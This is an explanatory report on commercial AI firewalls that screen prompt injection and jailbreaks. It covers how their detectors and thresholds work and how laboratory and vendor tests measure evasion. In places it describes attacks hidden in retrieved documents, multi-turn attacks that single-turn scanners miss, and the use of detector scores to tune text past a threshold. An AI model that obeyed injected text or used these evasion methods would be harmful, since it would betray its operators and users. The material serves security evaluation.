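# Independent tests of commercial AI firewalls: how evasion is measured and what it means for layered controls

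## What an AI firewall is and how it decides

An AI firewall is a commercial product that inspects, and can block, the text going into and out of a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. Many vendors call it a "guardrail". Companies buy these products largely to defend against prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. A component called the detector labels each text as an attack or as harmless. Evasion means getting the detector to label an attack as harmless.

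### One request and the points of inspection

Suppose an assistant can answer questions from a company's documents and send email, and an employee asks it to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to the finance team. A firewall can inspect this user prompt when the application receives it. The application then searches the company's files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The firewall can inspect these passages too. The model reads the prompt and the passages and produces output, which the firewall can check before anyone sees it. Some of that output is a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a piece of software, in this case the mail program with a given recipient and message. The firewall can check the tool call before the email is sent. The model also reads whatever the tool returns,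 so that text should be checked as carefully as a retrieved document.

Products cover these points unevenly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes checking the prompt on its way in and the response on its way out. Microsoft scans user input for attacks by the user and for attacks hidden in documents, and scans tool results for the second kind. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves developers to decide where to place checks. Its *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* lists checks before the prompt goes to the model, after the response, before a tool runs and after it returns. AWS's worked example for programmers checks user messages, the parameters of a tool call and the tool's result. Cisco also inspects traffic in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

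An AI firewall can detect an attack only in the content it receives. If it scans only an employee's question about a contract, it will miss a hostile passage in the contract itself. It may also lack context from earlier messages. Google Cloud states that Model Armor treats every prompt and response as a single turn and keeps no conversation history, so an attack that builds up over several messages reaches it in pieces.

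### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content the model reads. In the contract example, an indirect injection would be a passage that the supplier, or someone who had tampered with the file, wrote for the assistant instead of the human reader. The employee has done nothing wrong and may never notice the passage. Shao (2024) writes in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA* that such attacks are possible whenever an application processes information that neither its developer nor its user wrote. An assistant that reads email or company files does this for most of the working day.

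A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. It breaks the rules of the company that trained the model, and if it succeeds, the output is usually obviously objectionable. An injection breaks the rules of whoever operates the application, and the result can look ordinary. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a banking assistant diverted into giving cooking advice. An email with the wrong attachment also looks like a normal email. A filter that looks for harmful content may therefore miss an injection.

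Vendors categorize these attacks differently. AWS separates jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions), and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a way to run each check on its own. Google uses a single filter for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Microsoft divides attacks by origin into "user prompt attacks", which it formerly called jailbreak risk, and "document attacks". Two products' figures for "jailbreak detection" may therefore cover different sets of attacks.

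A language model can't reliably ignore instructions in a document because it has no strict separation between commands and data. In conventional software, the programmer can keep the two apart. For example, a database can receive a query and its values separately, and then it never executes a value as a command, whatever the value contains. With a language model, the application joins the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes its continuation from the whole sequence. Markers can show who wrote which part, and training can teach the model to give some parts more weight, but this learned tendency can fail on text unlike the training examples.

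The detector also has difficulty telling attacks from legitimate instructions. AWS points out that an attack often resembles the developer's own instructions, which also tell the model what role to play, so it asks developers to put tags around the user's part of the prompt. On two of its interfaces, a company that switches the feature on but forgets the tags gets no filtering of prompt attacks at all.

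Microsoft offers a partial remedy called Spotlighting, still in preview and off by default, which re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. Microsoft notes that the model's answers occasionally mention the encoding even though nobody asked about it. The encoding is part of the model's input, so its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

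### Rules, classifiers and judges

Detectors decide in one of three ways, and a single product can combine them.

Written rules are lists of forbidden words, patterns for things like card numbers, and lists of permitted or banned sources. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may do, describes commercial guardrails as offering configurable filters and allow and deny lists of this kind. Matching text against a list takes very little computing, so it adds negligible delay and costs almost nothing per request. The expense is the staff time needed to write and maintain the rules. The same input always gives the same verdict, and an administrator can see which rule fired. Rules work well for data with a fixed form but poorly against prompt injection, because the same instruction can be worded in endless ways.

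A small trained classifier is a neural network trained on examples of attacks and harmless texts. It gives each text a score for how closely it resembles the attacks. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Abaev and colleagues class among compact safety classifiers, works this way and runs before the main model. The classifier can recognise wordings that nobody listed, as long as they resemble something in its training data. It needs one pass through a network far smaller than the model it protects, so it takes more compute than a rule but much less than a call to a full language model. It is hard to determine why the classifier gave a text a particular score.

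The remaining design uses a second language model as a judge. The operator gives it the text and a policy written in plain language, and asks for a verdict. A judge can use context that the other methods can't handle, such as whether an email to an outside address fits what the employee requested. It is also the slowest and most expensive option because every check requires another call to a language model, and it takes even longer if the judge writes out its reasoning. Like the model it guards, the judge receives its instructions and the attacker's text through a single channel, so the text may sway the judge too.

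The delay adds up in assistants that use tools. An assistant that makes ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, plus one on the opening prompt and one on the final answer, needs 22 checks. Run one after another, they would add about a second if each took an assumed 50 milliseconds, or 22 seconds if each used a judge that took one second. Text length can also affect the price. Google Cloud charges for Model Armor by the number of tokens in prompts and responses, so a long contract costs more to screen than the question about it.

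### From a score to a verdict

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a verdict. Texts that score at or above the threshold count as attacks, and the rest pass. AWS's newer interface gives the customer the score, which ranges from 0 to 1. In one sample result from AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, a text scores 0.6 for jailbreak and 0.2 for prompt leakage. The same text would count as a jailbreak attempt at a threshold of 0.5 but pass at 0.7.

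Other interfaces use named levels instead of a number, and the same name can have opposite meanings in different products. In Model Armor, "High" flags only text detected with high confidence, which makes it the most permissive of the three settings. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that "High" in Bedrock refers to the strength of the filter, which blocks even low-confidence detections. A test that sets both products to "High" therefore compares Model Armor at its most lenient with Bedrock at its strictest.

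A firewall can flag text as an attack without blocking it. Microsoft's customers choose between "annotate" and "block", and its results have separate fields for whether the product detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. Google Cloud recommends that new customers start in a mode that only logs.

A detector can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of all attacks that it labels harmless, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless inputs that it labels as attacks. The table shows the results for an imaginary detector that scored 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs once, with four different thresholds applied to those scores.

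| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Miss rate | Harmless inputs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 78 | 22 | 22% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 12% | 40 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 5% | 130 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 catches 35 more attacks but wrongly flags 128 more inputs. Only a better detector reduces both missed attacks and false flags. A miss rate alone is almost useless to a buyer, since a product that blocked every input would miss no attacks.

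The table also makes the detector look better than it would in use, because one input in eleven is an attack, and attacks are rarely that common in real traffic. Suppose that a million requests contain 100 attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches 88 of them and flags about 40,000 harmless requests, or roughly 450 false alarms for every attack caught. At 0.9, the ratio falls to about 33, but 40 attacks get through. The number of false alarms helps to explain why vendors tend to recommend lenient settings. Google Cloud says the most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can be serious, but its sample configuration starts at the medium level and uses "High", the most permissive level, for applications such as Gemini Enterprise. A laboratory that tests a product at its strictest setting may therefore be testing a configuration that few customers use.

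The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so it is hard to interpret unless the tester defines success. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, 12 attacks in 100 got past the detector, but the model behind it might follow only five of those. If success means a missed detection, the rate is 12%. If it means actual harm, such as an email sent to the wrong person, the rate is at most 5%. Counting missed detections can also understate harm, because a firewall in logging mode can detect every attack and prevent none.

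Results also depend on what the attacker can observe. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the product returns, usually a verdict and sometimes a score, while one with white-box access also sees the detector's internals, such as the learned weights that produce the score. A score helps a black-box attacker more than a verdict does, because it can show that a change to the text has brought it closer to the threshold, while a verdict stays the same until the text crosses it. Prompt Shields returns true or false. According to Classmethod's comparison of Amazon's two developer interfaces, the older one reports only whether the guardrail intervened, while the newer one returns the score. The score goes to the application, so someone typing into a chat window would not normally see it.

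### The products, and other things with the same name

The large cloud providers each sell an AI firewall alongside their models. Microsoft has Prompt Shields, long known under the Azure name and now part of Microsoft Foundry. Amazon has Bedrock Guardrails, and Google has Model Armor, which also works with applications on other clouds. Network security companies sell them too, including Cisco (AI Defense), Palo Alto Networks (Prisma AIRS) and F5 (AI Guardrails). Lakera Guard began at a specialist start-up, Lakera, which the security company Check Point agreed to buy in September 2025. Acquisitions like this can change a product's name or its detector, so old test results should be reported with their date and product version. There are also national markets. In Russia, CNews' *Защита ИИ в корпоративной среде* (2026) compares products from Russian and foreign developers and ranks Orion Soft's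 StarGuard AI first.

Meta's Prompt Guard, by contrast, is an open detector, a model that anyone can download and run. It only labels text, so the user has to build the software that blocks text, keeps logs and applies company policy. Researchers can study its internals and so can run white-box tests. A weakness they find may or may not exist in a commercial product whose detector is secret.

AI firewalls take their name from web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites. According to SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a test plan from a commercial laboratory, web application firewalls apply fixed rules and known attack signatures to web traffic, while AI firewalls make probabilistic judgements about natural language, retrieved context and tool calls. Some products blur this distinction. Mehr News Agency's *Cloudflare فایروال ویژه هوش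 مصنوعی معرفی کرد* describes Cloudflare's Firewall for AI as a web application firewall for applications that use language models. It keeps established functions such as rate limiting and adds a layer, then still in development, that analyses prompts. According to the article, troublesome requests in natural language are harder to identify than attacks with a known signature.

"AI firewall" can also mean a network firewall that uses AI to find malicious traffic. In September 2026 a laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute released its first test results for "AI firewalls", and Huawei's HiSecEngine USG6855G passed against the industry standard T/CCIA006-2026. 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), which is promotional in tone, says the device recognises unknown malicious traffic and AI-generated attacks, but gives no detection rates and does not mention prompt injection.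 环球网's *IDC:华为UTM防火墙2025年全球出货量非北美厂商第一* also describes Huawei's wider USG6000G series as network firewalls with dedicated AI hardware and detection algorithms. Passing the Chinese test is therefore no evidence of how well a product protects a language model from hostile text.

Some products fit both meanings. Tencent Cloud's *AI Security* describes a module of an ordinary cloud network firewall. The module inventories a customer's AI applications, audits their traffic and looks for data leaks.

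## How to set up a fair test

The miss rate of an AI firewall depends partly on the tester's choices, from the product's settings to the definition of success. To compare products fairly, a tester has to apply the same choices to every product and publish enough detail for outsiders to see what the figures cover. SecureIQLab, for example, published its plan in March 2026, before testing began. The plan has 24 attack scenarios covering input, output and retrieval, and 8 false-positive scenarios with harmless requests. The laboratory wrote the plan to the standard of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body with rules on how laboratories announce tests and treat vendors.

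### The product and its settings

Testers should record the test dates as well as the product version, because many AI firewalls are cloud services whose detectors the vendor can change without the customer installing anything. In its service terms, AWS (2026) reserves the right to apply upgrades and patches from time to time and promises only reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance. If the customer sees no version number, the dates may be the only way for testers to show which detector they tested.

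SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including Google's Model Armor, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and Check Point's Lakera, but none from Microsoft, Amazon or Cisco. It excluded standalone firewalls for AI agents and for the Model Context Protocol. One scenario checks whether a product stops a manipulated model from running a plugin it shouldn't, but SecureIQLab says this doesn't assess dedicated agent firewalls. The test therefore can't help a company whose assistant sends email or changes files evaluate products built specifically for agents.

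The tester then has to choose how to configure the products. SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended defaults, switches on every generally available protection within the test's scope, and adds no rules of its own. Default settings show what a customer gets without much effort. An expert can tune a product to show what it is capable of, but the result then partly measures the expert's skill. A third option is to adjust every product until it flags the same share of a harmless sample, say 1%, and then compare miss rates. This is probably the fairest way to compare detectors, but it only works if the products offer a score or enough sensitivity levels.

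A default can also be ambiguous. A laboratory that followed Google Cloud's advice to start in log-only mode would record no blocked attacks. SecureIQLab schedules a round of vendor feedback on the configuration before testing, which should catch such cases.

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the settings can matter. Li and colleagues compared their own company's product with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. For Microsoft's Azure service, they counted a text as blocked if it received any harmful-content severity above zero. For Lakera, they counted only high-confidence detections. Azure flagged the most harmless texts. Li and colleagues attribute this to a common deficiency in current guardrails, but the low threshold they chose for Azure may explain part of it.

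### The attacker and the attacks

Every product should face an attacker with the same access and the same number of attempts. The tester should state whether the attacker sees the detector's scores, as a developer might, or only what an ordinary user sees.

In a fixed-set test, the tester writes the attacks in advance and runs the same ones against every product, which makes the results easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack after seeing how the product responds, so the texts differ between products. A fair comparison then requires equal effort against each product, meaning the same attacker, the same starting material and the same number of tries.

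SecureIQLab combines predefined cases, automated scripts and manual attacks by its staff. In a separate announcement about its testing platform, SecureIQLab (2026) describes AI agents that generate and adapt scenarios in real time and learn from each engagement. Such agents may behave more like real attackers, but they make a test harder to repeat. If they keep learning during a comparison, the last product tested will face a more practised attacker than the first did. SecureIQLab isolates each vendor's test environment to prevent "shared learning effects", but it is unclear whether this also covers what the attacking agents have learned.

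Of the 24 attack scenarios, eight concern input, 13 output and three retrieval. Only five refer to prompt injection by name. Another three involve extracting or exploiting the developer's hidden instructions. The rest include payment card numbers in prompts, floods of requests and invented citations. A product could therefore score well overall but poorly on prompt injection, so a buyer who cares mainly about injection should ask for those five results separately.

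Some scenarios may not test the firewall alone either. In one, SecureIQLab checks whether the application safely encodes web code written by the model, and in another, whether it safely handles the model's database queries. The application's programmers are normally responsible for both, so the results may depend on the laboratory's test application as well as the firewall.

SecureIQLab does not publish the number of attacks in each scenario but offers details on request. Laboratories have a good reason to keep attack texts secret, because a vendor can train a detector on anything public. Li and colleagues drew all 1,018 of their texts from eight public datasets, so any of the four vendors could have trained on some of them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the attacks were difficult or realistic. A laboratory could reduce this problem by publishing the counts and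 a small sample of the attacks while keeping the rest secret.

### The harmless traffic

SecureIQLab's eight false-positive scenarios use requests that resemble attacks or data leaks. They include training material about prompt injection, hostile text that a user quotes for analysis, order numbers that look like credentials, and very long documents. The scenarios are a useful check because detectors are especially likely to misclassify these requests. But they don't measure how often a product would interrupt ordinary work, because most business requests look nothing like an attack.

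The harmless texts in Li and colleagues' comparison have the same limitation. All 166 came from datasets of harmful prompts, and human reviewers later judged that they posed no real threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors flag such borderline texts more often than ordinary ones.

A tester therefore also needs a large sample of ordinary traffic. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless inputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3/*n*. With 166 inputs and no false flags, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, or 18,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no false flags. SecureIQLab used 1,487 harmless requests in a test of web application protection, enough for a limit of about 0.2% if none were flagged. Its AI firewall plan doesn't specify how many harmless requests to use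 or how to convert false flags into points.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Li and colleagues rank their own product first for avoiding false positives because it flagged 16 of the 166 harmless texts, while AWS's product flagged 17. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 166 is about 6% to 15%, which includes the observed rates of all three competitors.

### What counts as success

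Missed detections and actual harm require different tests. To test detection, the tester sends each text straight to the firewall and records the label it returns, as Li and colleagues did. This is practical for thousands of texts, and the result depends only on the firewall.

A verdict test doesn't check whether the application sends every text to the firewall, whether the model follows an attack that the firewall misses, or whether another control stops that attack. Altering an attack to get past the detector may also produce text that the model no longer follows.

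To test for harm, the tester builds a working application and checks, for example, whether an email went to the wrong address. This covers the steps a verdict test leaves out, but the result also depends on the model, its instructions and the permissions of its tools. A firewall can look effective because the model behind it rarely obeys injected instructions, and the result may change when the company switches models. These tests take longer to run and miss any harm the tester didn't think to look for.

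Running the same attacks without the firewall helps separate its effect from the model's. In the earlier example, the detector misses 12 of 100 attacks and the model follows five of those. If the unprotected model follows 30 of the 100, the firewall has prevented 25 harmful outcomes. If the unprotected model follows only the same five, the firewall has prevented none, even though it caught 88 attacks.

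SecureIQLab's design combines parts of both approaches. The laboratory runs working applications with synthetic personal data and planted "canary" values, which reveal a leak if they turn up where they shouldn't. But its security score depends on whether the product blocked each attack and whether the product logged it.

### How SecureIQLab scores an attack

A product scores 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without logging, 25% for one it logs but doesn't block, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. The table applies these values to three hypothetical products that each face 100 equally weighted attacks.

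| Product | Blocked and logged | Blocked only | Logged only | Neither | Block rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80 |
| Y | 0 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 71.25 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 25 |

Product X lets through four times as many attacks as Product Y but scores higher. A product that silently blocked 33 attacks and missed the rest would score 24.75, slightly less than Product Z, which blocks nothing.

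Readers therefore cannot work out the block rate from the score alone. Product Y scores 71.25 by blocking 95 of 100 attacks and logging none. A product that logged all 100 would get about the same score by blocking 62, because it would earn 62 full marks plus a quarter mark for each of the other 38.

SecureIQLab (2026) justifies the penalty for silent blocking by arguing that a security team can't investigate an attack it doesn't know about. The argument is reasonable when the attacker is likely to return, since an alert lets staff suspend an account or remove a hostile document. Logging is less useful when the harm is immediate, because staff can't recall an email after it has been sent. Some companies keep their own record of every request the firewall rejects, so they may prefer Product Y. A buyer should ask for all four counts in each scenario and weight them to suit its own application.

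SecureIQLab intends to weight the results by risk and by relevance to businesses, but version 1.0 of its plan does not give the weights. Without them, a reader can't recalculate the overall score from the results for each scenario.

### Repetitions, disputes and disclosure

SecureIQLab will run each test case for "multiple iterations" but doesn't specify how many. Li and colleagues report no repetitions. Repetition matters because a language model, whether the one under attack or a judge inside the firewall, can respond differently to the same text each time. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in ten, a single run will usually miss it, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A useful report would give both the average success rate per attempt and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once.

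Repeating the same attacks can't replace testing a larger number of different ones. If a product blocks 80 of 100 different attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its block rate runs from about 71% to 87%. Even that interval assumes the 100 attacks are a random sample of those the product will meet, which is rarely true.

Vendors can check SecureIQLab's preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them with evidence. The laboratory does limited retesting if it confirms a configuration error, and it applies any scoring change to all vendors. This process protects vendors from the tester's mistakes, but it may raise scores overall because vendors have more reason to contest errors that hurt their products than to report errors that help them.

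If the laboratory finds a new vulnerability, it tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before disclosing it publicly. This protects customers, but it means the published score may describe a detector that the vendor has since improved. SecureIQLab planned to start testing on 18 May 2026 and publish the results on 20 July.

A vendor can ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute period ends, even after seeing its results. SecureIQLab accepts three grounds for withdrawal: the product is out of scope, it is not generally available, or publication would not serve the public interest. The last ground gives the laboratory considerable discretion. SecureIQLab will list a vendor that withdraws after testing as "Tested, not published", so readers can at least see that a result is missing.

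Commenting on a cloud firewall test in an announcement by SecureIQLab (2026), AMTSO's chief operating officer, John Hawes, said AMTSO's standard exists to establish whether a tester applied its method equally to every product. That is a narrower matter than the quality of the test, since a laboratory could presumably meet the requirement with easy attacks. Readers can look up the AI firewall test under TP193, the number given in AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The plan's attestation page instead gives TP158, which belongs to the cloud firewall test.

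### Who tests and who pays

University researchers usually have no firewall to sell, and they tend to describe their methods in detail. But they need publications, and a dramatic failure is easier to publish than a successful defence. They may also favour open detectors, which they can study without a vendor's permission, and they have little incentive to retest a product after the vendor fixes it.

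A university's name on a paper doesn't rule out a commercial interest. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, worked with Lancaster University to study what happens when attack text is altered. Firms that sell security testing benefit when firewalls fail, because failures give customers a reason to buy tests.

Rival vendors have the most obvious conflict of interest. Li and colleagues work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, whose DKnownAI Guard came first on both of their measures. They chose the datasets, reviewed the labels and decided which responses counted as a block. Even an honest developer may favour its own product, because it knows how to configure that product much better than its competitors' products. Some of the results are still informative, because Li and colleagues had no reason to flatter a competitor. They found that Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks, close to the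 96.5% for their own product.

Customers can test a product with their own application and traffic, so their results are the most relevant to their own decisions. But they may lack the skill to write difficult attacks, the person who chose the product may be reluctant to find fault with it, and few customers have a reason to publish their results.

Independent laboratories sometimes fund their own tests. SecureIQLab does so for its AI firewall test and says that vendors have no influence on the method or results. But vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. After its cloud firewall test, SecureIQLab (2026) invited vendors to ask about reprints and badge licences, and Palo Alto Networks (2026) promoted the comparative report as validation of its "cloud leadership". A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy these rights, so a laboratory that sells them may earn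 more when more products do well. This is a reason to examine the scoring closely, but it is not evidence that SecureIQLab has changed any scores.

Laboratories also test on commission. F5 says it hired SecureIQLab to assess its AI Guardrails, and it offers the report on its website. A vendor that commissions a test can choose the timing and may have a say in the configuration and the types of attack. Depending on the contract, it may also keep a bad result private. SecureIQLab also listed an F5 product for its self-funded comparison, so "tested by SecureIQLab" can refer to either arrangement.

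### Contract terms that limit publication

Some licences forbid customers to publish test results. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) bars customers from publishing any benchmark, performance or comparison test of the company's products, including tests by contractors they hire. The clause doesn't forbid private testing. The company can still promote favourable results, so the published results are likely to look better than the full set would.

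AWS allows customers to publish benchmarks if they give the public and AWS everything needed to repeat them. This makes results easier to check, but it appears to rule out keeping the attack texts secret. AWS could then use those texts to improve its detector before the next test. Anyone who publishes a benchmark must also let AWS benchmark their own products, even if their own terms forbid it. Preview services have stricter rules. AWS treats test observations as confidential, and customers may use them only for internal evaluation.

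Google Cloud's terms appear to require customers to get Google's written consent before publishing test results, according to a customer who quotes them in *DeWitt Clause*, a Google developer forum discussion titled with the usual term for such restrictions. The customer was asking about databases, and Google may have changed the terms since.

Firms that sell testing impose limits too. Mindgard's *End User License Agreement* (2026) bars customers from benchmarking the company's software or probing it for vulnerabilities. It also limits customers to internal use of the software's results about their own models.

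These terms can affect laboratories as well as ordinary customers. AMTSO's rules allow a laboratory to include a product whose vendor has not signed up to participate. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), a record of another laboratory's test of security software, lists only two of the eight vendors as formal participants. SecureIQLab's timetable also allows for buying a product if its vendor doesn't volunteer. A laboratory that buys a product under a standard licence may have to accept the ban on publication unless it negotiates an exception first.

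## What tests with fixed sets of attacks show

Laboratories, vendors and researchers published several tests in 2026 that used attacks written in advance. Their headline figures range from 35% to 100% of attacks caught. The tests cover different kinds of product and attack, and several omit the false positive rate, so readers can't combine the figures into a single ranking.

### When most products score 100%

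In August 2026 SecureIQLab released results for 12 cloud-based web application firewalls. The tests were the first in their series to include attacks on language models. On prompt injection, nine of the 12 products scored 100% and the weakest scored 35%. SecureIQLab paid for the tests itself.

A buyer can use these results to rule out the product that scored 35%, but not to choose among the nine at the top. The test contained no attacks that some of the nine blocked and others missed, so they may be equally good, or they may differ widely on harder attacks.

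Luck also affects the score if the set is small. A product that misses one attack in 20 has a 21% chance of a perfect score on 30 attacks, but practically no chance on 300. SecureIQLab used 1,608 attacks across the whole test, but its announcement doesn't give the number of prompt injections.

David Ellis, SecureIQLab's vice-president of research, lists prompt injection among the gaps that the test measured, but only three products fell short on it. The group averaged 99.4% against attacks that exploit unsafe handling of a model's output. SecureIQLab leaves the language-model results out of its overall security score, so a product can score well overall and still fail on prompt injection.

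The products differed more clearly in their false alarms. Four flagged none of 1,452 harmless requests, the median product flagged nine (0.6%), and the worst flagged 275 (18.9%). But SecureIQLab scored its 35 harmless language-model requests separately, and a product that flagged none of them could still flag about 8% of such requests in a larger sample.

F5 (2026) reports a similarly high detection rate for its AI Guardrails. In a commissioned test, SecureIQLab ran 19,679 attacks in ten categories against the product, which blocked 19,356 (98.36%). It blocked 99.33% of the prompt injections. F5 states that it had no part in designing or running the test.

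With 19,679 attacks in the set, the margin of error on the overall figure is only about 0.2 percentage points. That margin applies only to attacks like those in the set, and the true margin is wider if many of them are variants of a few originals. F5 describes the prompt injection category as inputs crafted to override the application's instructions, so the 99.33% may not cover instructions hidden in documents. The lowest result F5 publishes for any category is 95.7%, for unsafe output, where about one attack in 23 got through.

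F5's web pages don't include a false positive rate, and a buyer can't judge the detection rate without one. In another SecureIQLab test, F5's web firewall with AI Guardrails added blocked 95% of prompt injections, so its miss rate was about seven times as high. The two tests probably used different attacks and may have used different configurations.

SecureIQLab planned to test competing AI firewalls with the same method. Its announcement, *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026), scheduled the results for Black Hat USA, a security conference in early August, and AMTSO listed 20 July as the publication date. Searches in October 2026 found no published report. NSS Labs, another testing company, has announced a method in which vendors don't see all the test cases in advance. That should make it harder to tune a product to the test, but the announcement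 doesn't include results for particular products.

### Tests by companies with a stake in the result

Li and colleagues, who work for the maker of DKnownAI Guard, published their comparison in April 2026. They sent the same 852 attacks to four products. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5%, Lakera Guard 95.3%, AWS's product 87.2% and Microsoft's 83.9%.

Only ten attacks separate the first two products, too few to establish which is better. The gap between those two and the cloud providers is too large to be due to chance. The low threshold Li and colleagues chose for Microsoft's product doesn't explain its result either, since a low threshold should have raised the detection rate. The public datasets might explain the gap if some vendors trained on them more than others.

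The 96.5% figure includes any text that triggered either the attack detector or the harmful-content detector. The attacks include requests for hate speech, pornography and violent content, so a product could get credit for blocking a hateful injection when it had detected only the hateful content. Li and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't work out the detection rate for prompt injection alone.

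*When Model Guardrails Break* (Suisa and Oxenberg, 2026) reports a much worse result for AprielGuard, an open detector from the software company ServiceNow. AprielGuard detected 883 of about 1,500 attacks (57.8%). Suisa and Oxenberg work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

Suisa and Oxenberg counted every undetected attack as a successful compromise, but they connected no language model behind the detector, so their 42.2% is the share of attacks the detector missed. They also write that 232 jailbreaks got through and allowed forbidden responses to be generated, which they couldn't establish without a model.

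Some of the other counts are hard to interpret. The detection figures imply about 645 missed attacks, yet Suisa and Oxenberg report 1,014 bypasses of custom policy rules. Perhaps one attack could break several rules, in which case the larger number counts violations. Suisa and Oxenberg also report detection rates between 81.7% and 100% for five ways of disguising an attack. Since the overall rate was 57.8%, the detector must have caught a much smaller share of the attacks outside those five groups.

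Lasso's software produced the attacks by disguising a set of base prompts in different ways. If AprielGuard failed to detect one base prompt, it could fail on many versions of it, so these 1,500 attacks provide less evidence than 1,500 unrelated ones would.

Enkrypt AI's *When Guardrails Bend* covers products that more companies are likely to use: Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. The security company advertises 2,160 attack attempts and "significant gaps" in the defences. Its public page doesn't give success rates or define success, so it can't be used to choose between the products. It is also unclear whether 2,160 is the number of attempts per product or the total.

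| Products tested | Attacks | Harmless inputs | What counts as caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 web application firewalls | 1,608, of which an unstated number were prompt injections | 1,452, plus 35 for language models | Laboratory's score for prompt injection defence | 35% to 100% |
| F5 AI Guardrails | 19,679 | None reported | Product blocks the attack | 98.36% |
| DKnownAI Guard, Lakera Guard, AWS, Microsoft | 852 | 166 borderline texts | Either of two detectors fires | 83.9% to 96.5% |
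| AprielGuard | About 1,500 | None reported | Detector flags the text | 57.8% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Meta products | 2,160 attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

F5's product probably isn't as far ahead of AprielGuard as it looks in the table, because the two were tested on different attacks. Either company could have obtained a very different figure with an easier or harder set of attacks.

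### Detection, false alarms, delay and cost

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured false alarms, delay and cost as well as detection. It tested 33 "supervision systems" from 17 developers. The term covers both specialised detectors, such as Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4, and general-purpose language models used as judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the researchers works for a vendor of these products, and the UK's AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant.

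The project's earlier round, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), found that general-purpose models simply asked whether a request was harmful outperformed commercial detectors. The title refers to a common observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. The newer results support this for jailbreaks but not for the other tasks.

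Waibl and Michalak's team tested each specialised system on the task it was mainly built for. For content moderation, which means recognising plainly harmful requests or responses, the team took requests from a set of 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless texts. For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful and harmless requests in wording typical of such attacks, which gave 6,406 prompts, and added three other collections. For prompt injection, they used two public datasets. The table shows some of the systems with the highest detection rates on each task.

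| Task | System | Type | Caught | False positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| Harmful responses | GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
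| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.019 |

In content moderation, the best specialised and general-purpose systems caught about the same share of harmful content, so the choice between them can depend on delay and cost. At the speeds measured for harmful responses, running the earlier example's 22 checks one after another would add about three seconds with Qwen3Guard and about 25 with GPT-5.2. A million checks would cost $86 with Qwen3Guard and $950 with GPT-5.2. Processing texts in batches makes the specialised model cheaper still, but a live assistant's checks can't always be delayed to form a batch.

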